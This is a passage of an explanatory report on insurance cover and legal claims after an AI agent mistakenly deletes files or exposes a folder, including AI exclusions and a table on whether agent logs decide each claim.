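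Whether a cyber policy pays often depends on what caused the loss. Many policies cover criminal attacks or unauthorised access, but the owner authorised the agent to use the laptop. A visitor who opened the scan folder may count as an unauthorised user, while the agent's deletion of the downloads may count as an operating mistake, which some policies cover only as an optional extra. A log showing that the agent made both changes could therefore help one claim and hurt the other.

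Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, applying to almost any use of AI, for some professional and management policies. Other insurers sell cover that expressly includes AI failures. The firm can't tell from its policy's title which approach its insurer has taken.

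A small business should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers damage from an agent that mistakenly deletes files or changes a security setting, both when the user approved the action and when they did not. It should also check that what it told the insurer about passwords and backups is accurate, because a wrong answer can put the cover at risk. After a loss, it should notify the insurer before hiring a recovery service or accepting blame, since many policies require the insurer's consent.

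Households have less to rely on. Some home policies cover purchased downloads, but they rarely pay much for deleted photographs.

### Where a log decides the claim

| Loss | Claimant | Possible defendant | Proof needed | Main obstacle | Does a log decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family photos deleted, EU | Household | Vendor or model developer | A defect, private files and a cost | The agent may predate the new rules | Often: it can show what the agent deleted, its version and any approval |
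| Family photos deleted, UK | Household | Trader that supplied the agent | Damage that reasonable care would have prevented | The Act may not cover the user's own photos | Partly: it shows the cause, not the standard of care |
| Family photos deleted, US | Household | Vendor | Carelessness, a broken warranty or a defect | Limits on claims for financial loss, and the vendor's terms | Rarely: the main dispute is legal |
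| Clients' accounts deleted | Firm | Vendor or IT provider | A breach of contract or carelessness | Liability caps, and no claim under the EU product directive | Partly: it can show who deleted the files, but not who had to back them up |
| Family papers exposed | Household | Vendor | Misuse of the papers and a resulting loss | The EU product directive excludes privacy harm | Only if it also shows who copied the papers |
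| Clients' papers exposed, EU | Individual client | Firm | A GDPR breach and actual damage | Showing that damage followed | Often: it shows how long the folder was open, and perhaps who opened it |
| Cost of dealing with the exposure | Firm | IT provider | That the provider made or carelessly approved D | The contract's scope and cap | Yes, if the dispute is over who approved D |
| Cost of dealing with the exposure | Firm | Its insurer | An event that the policy covers | An AI exclusion, or access that the owner authorised | Often, but it may favour the insurer |
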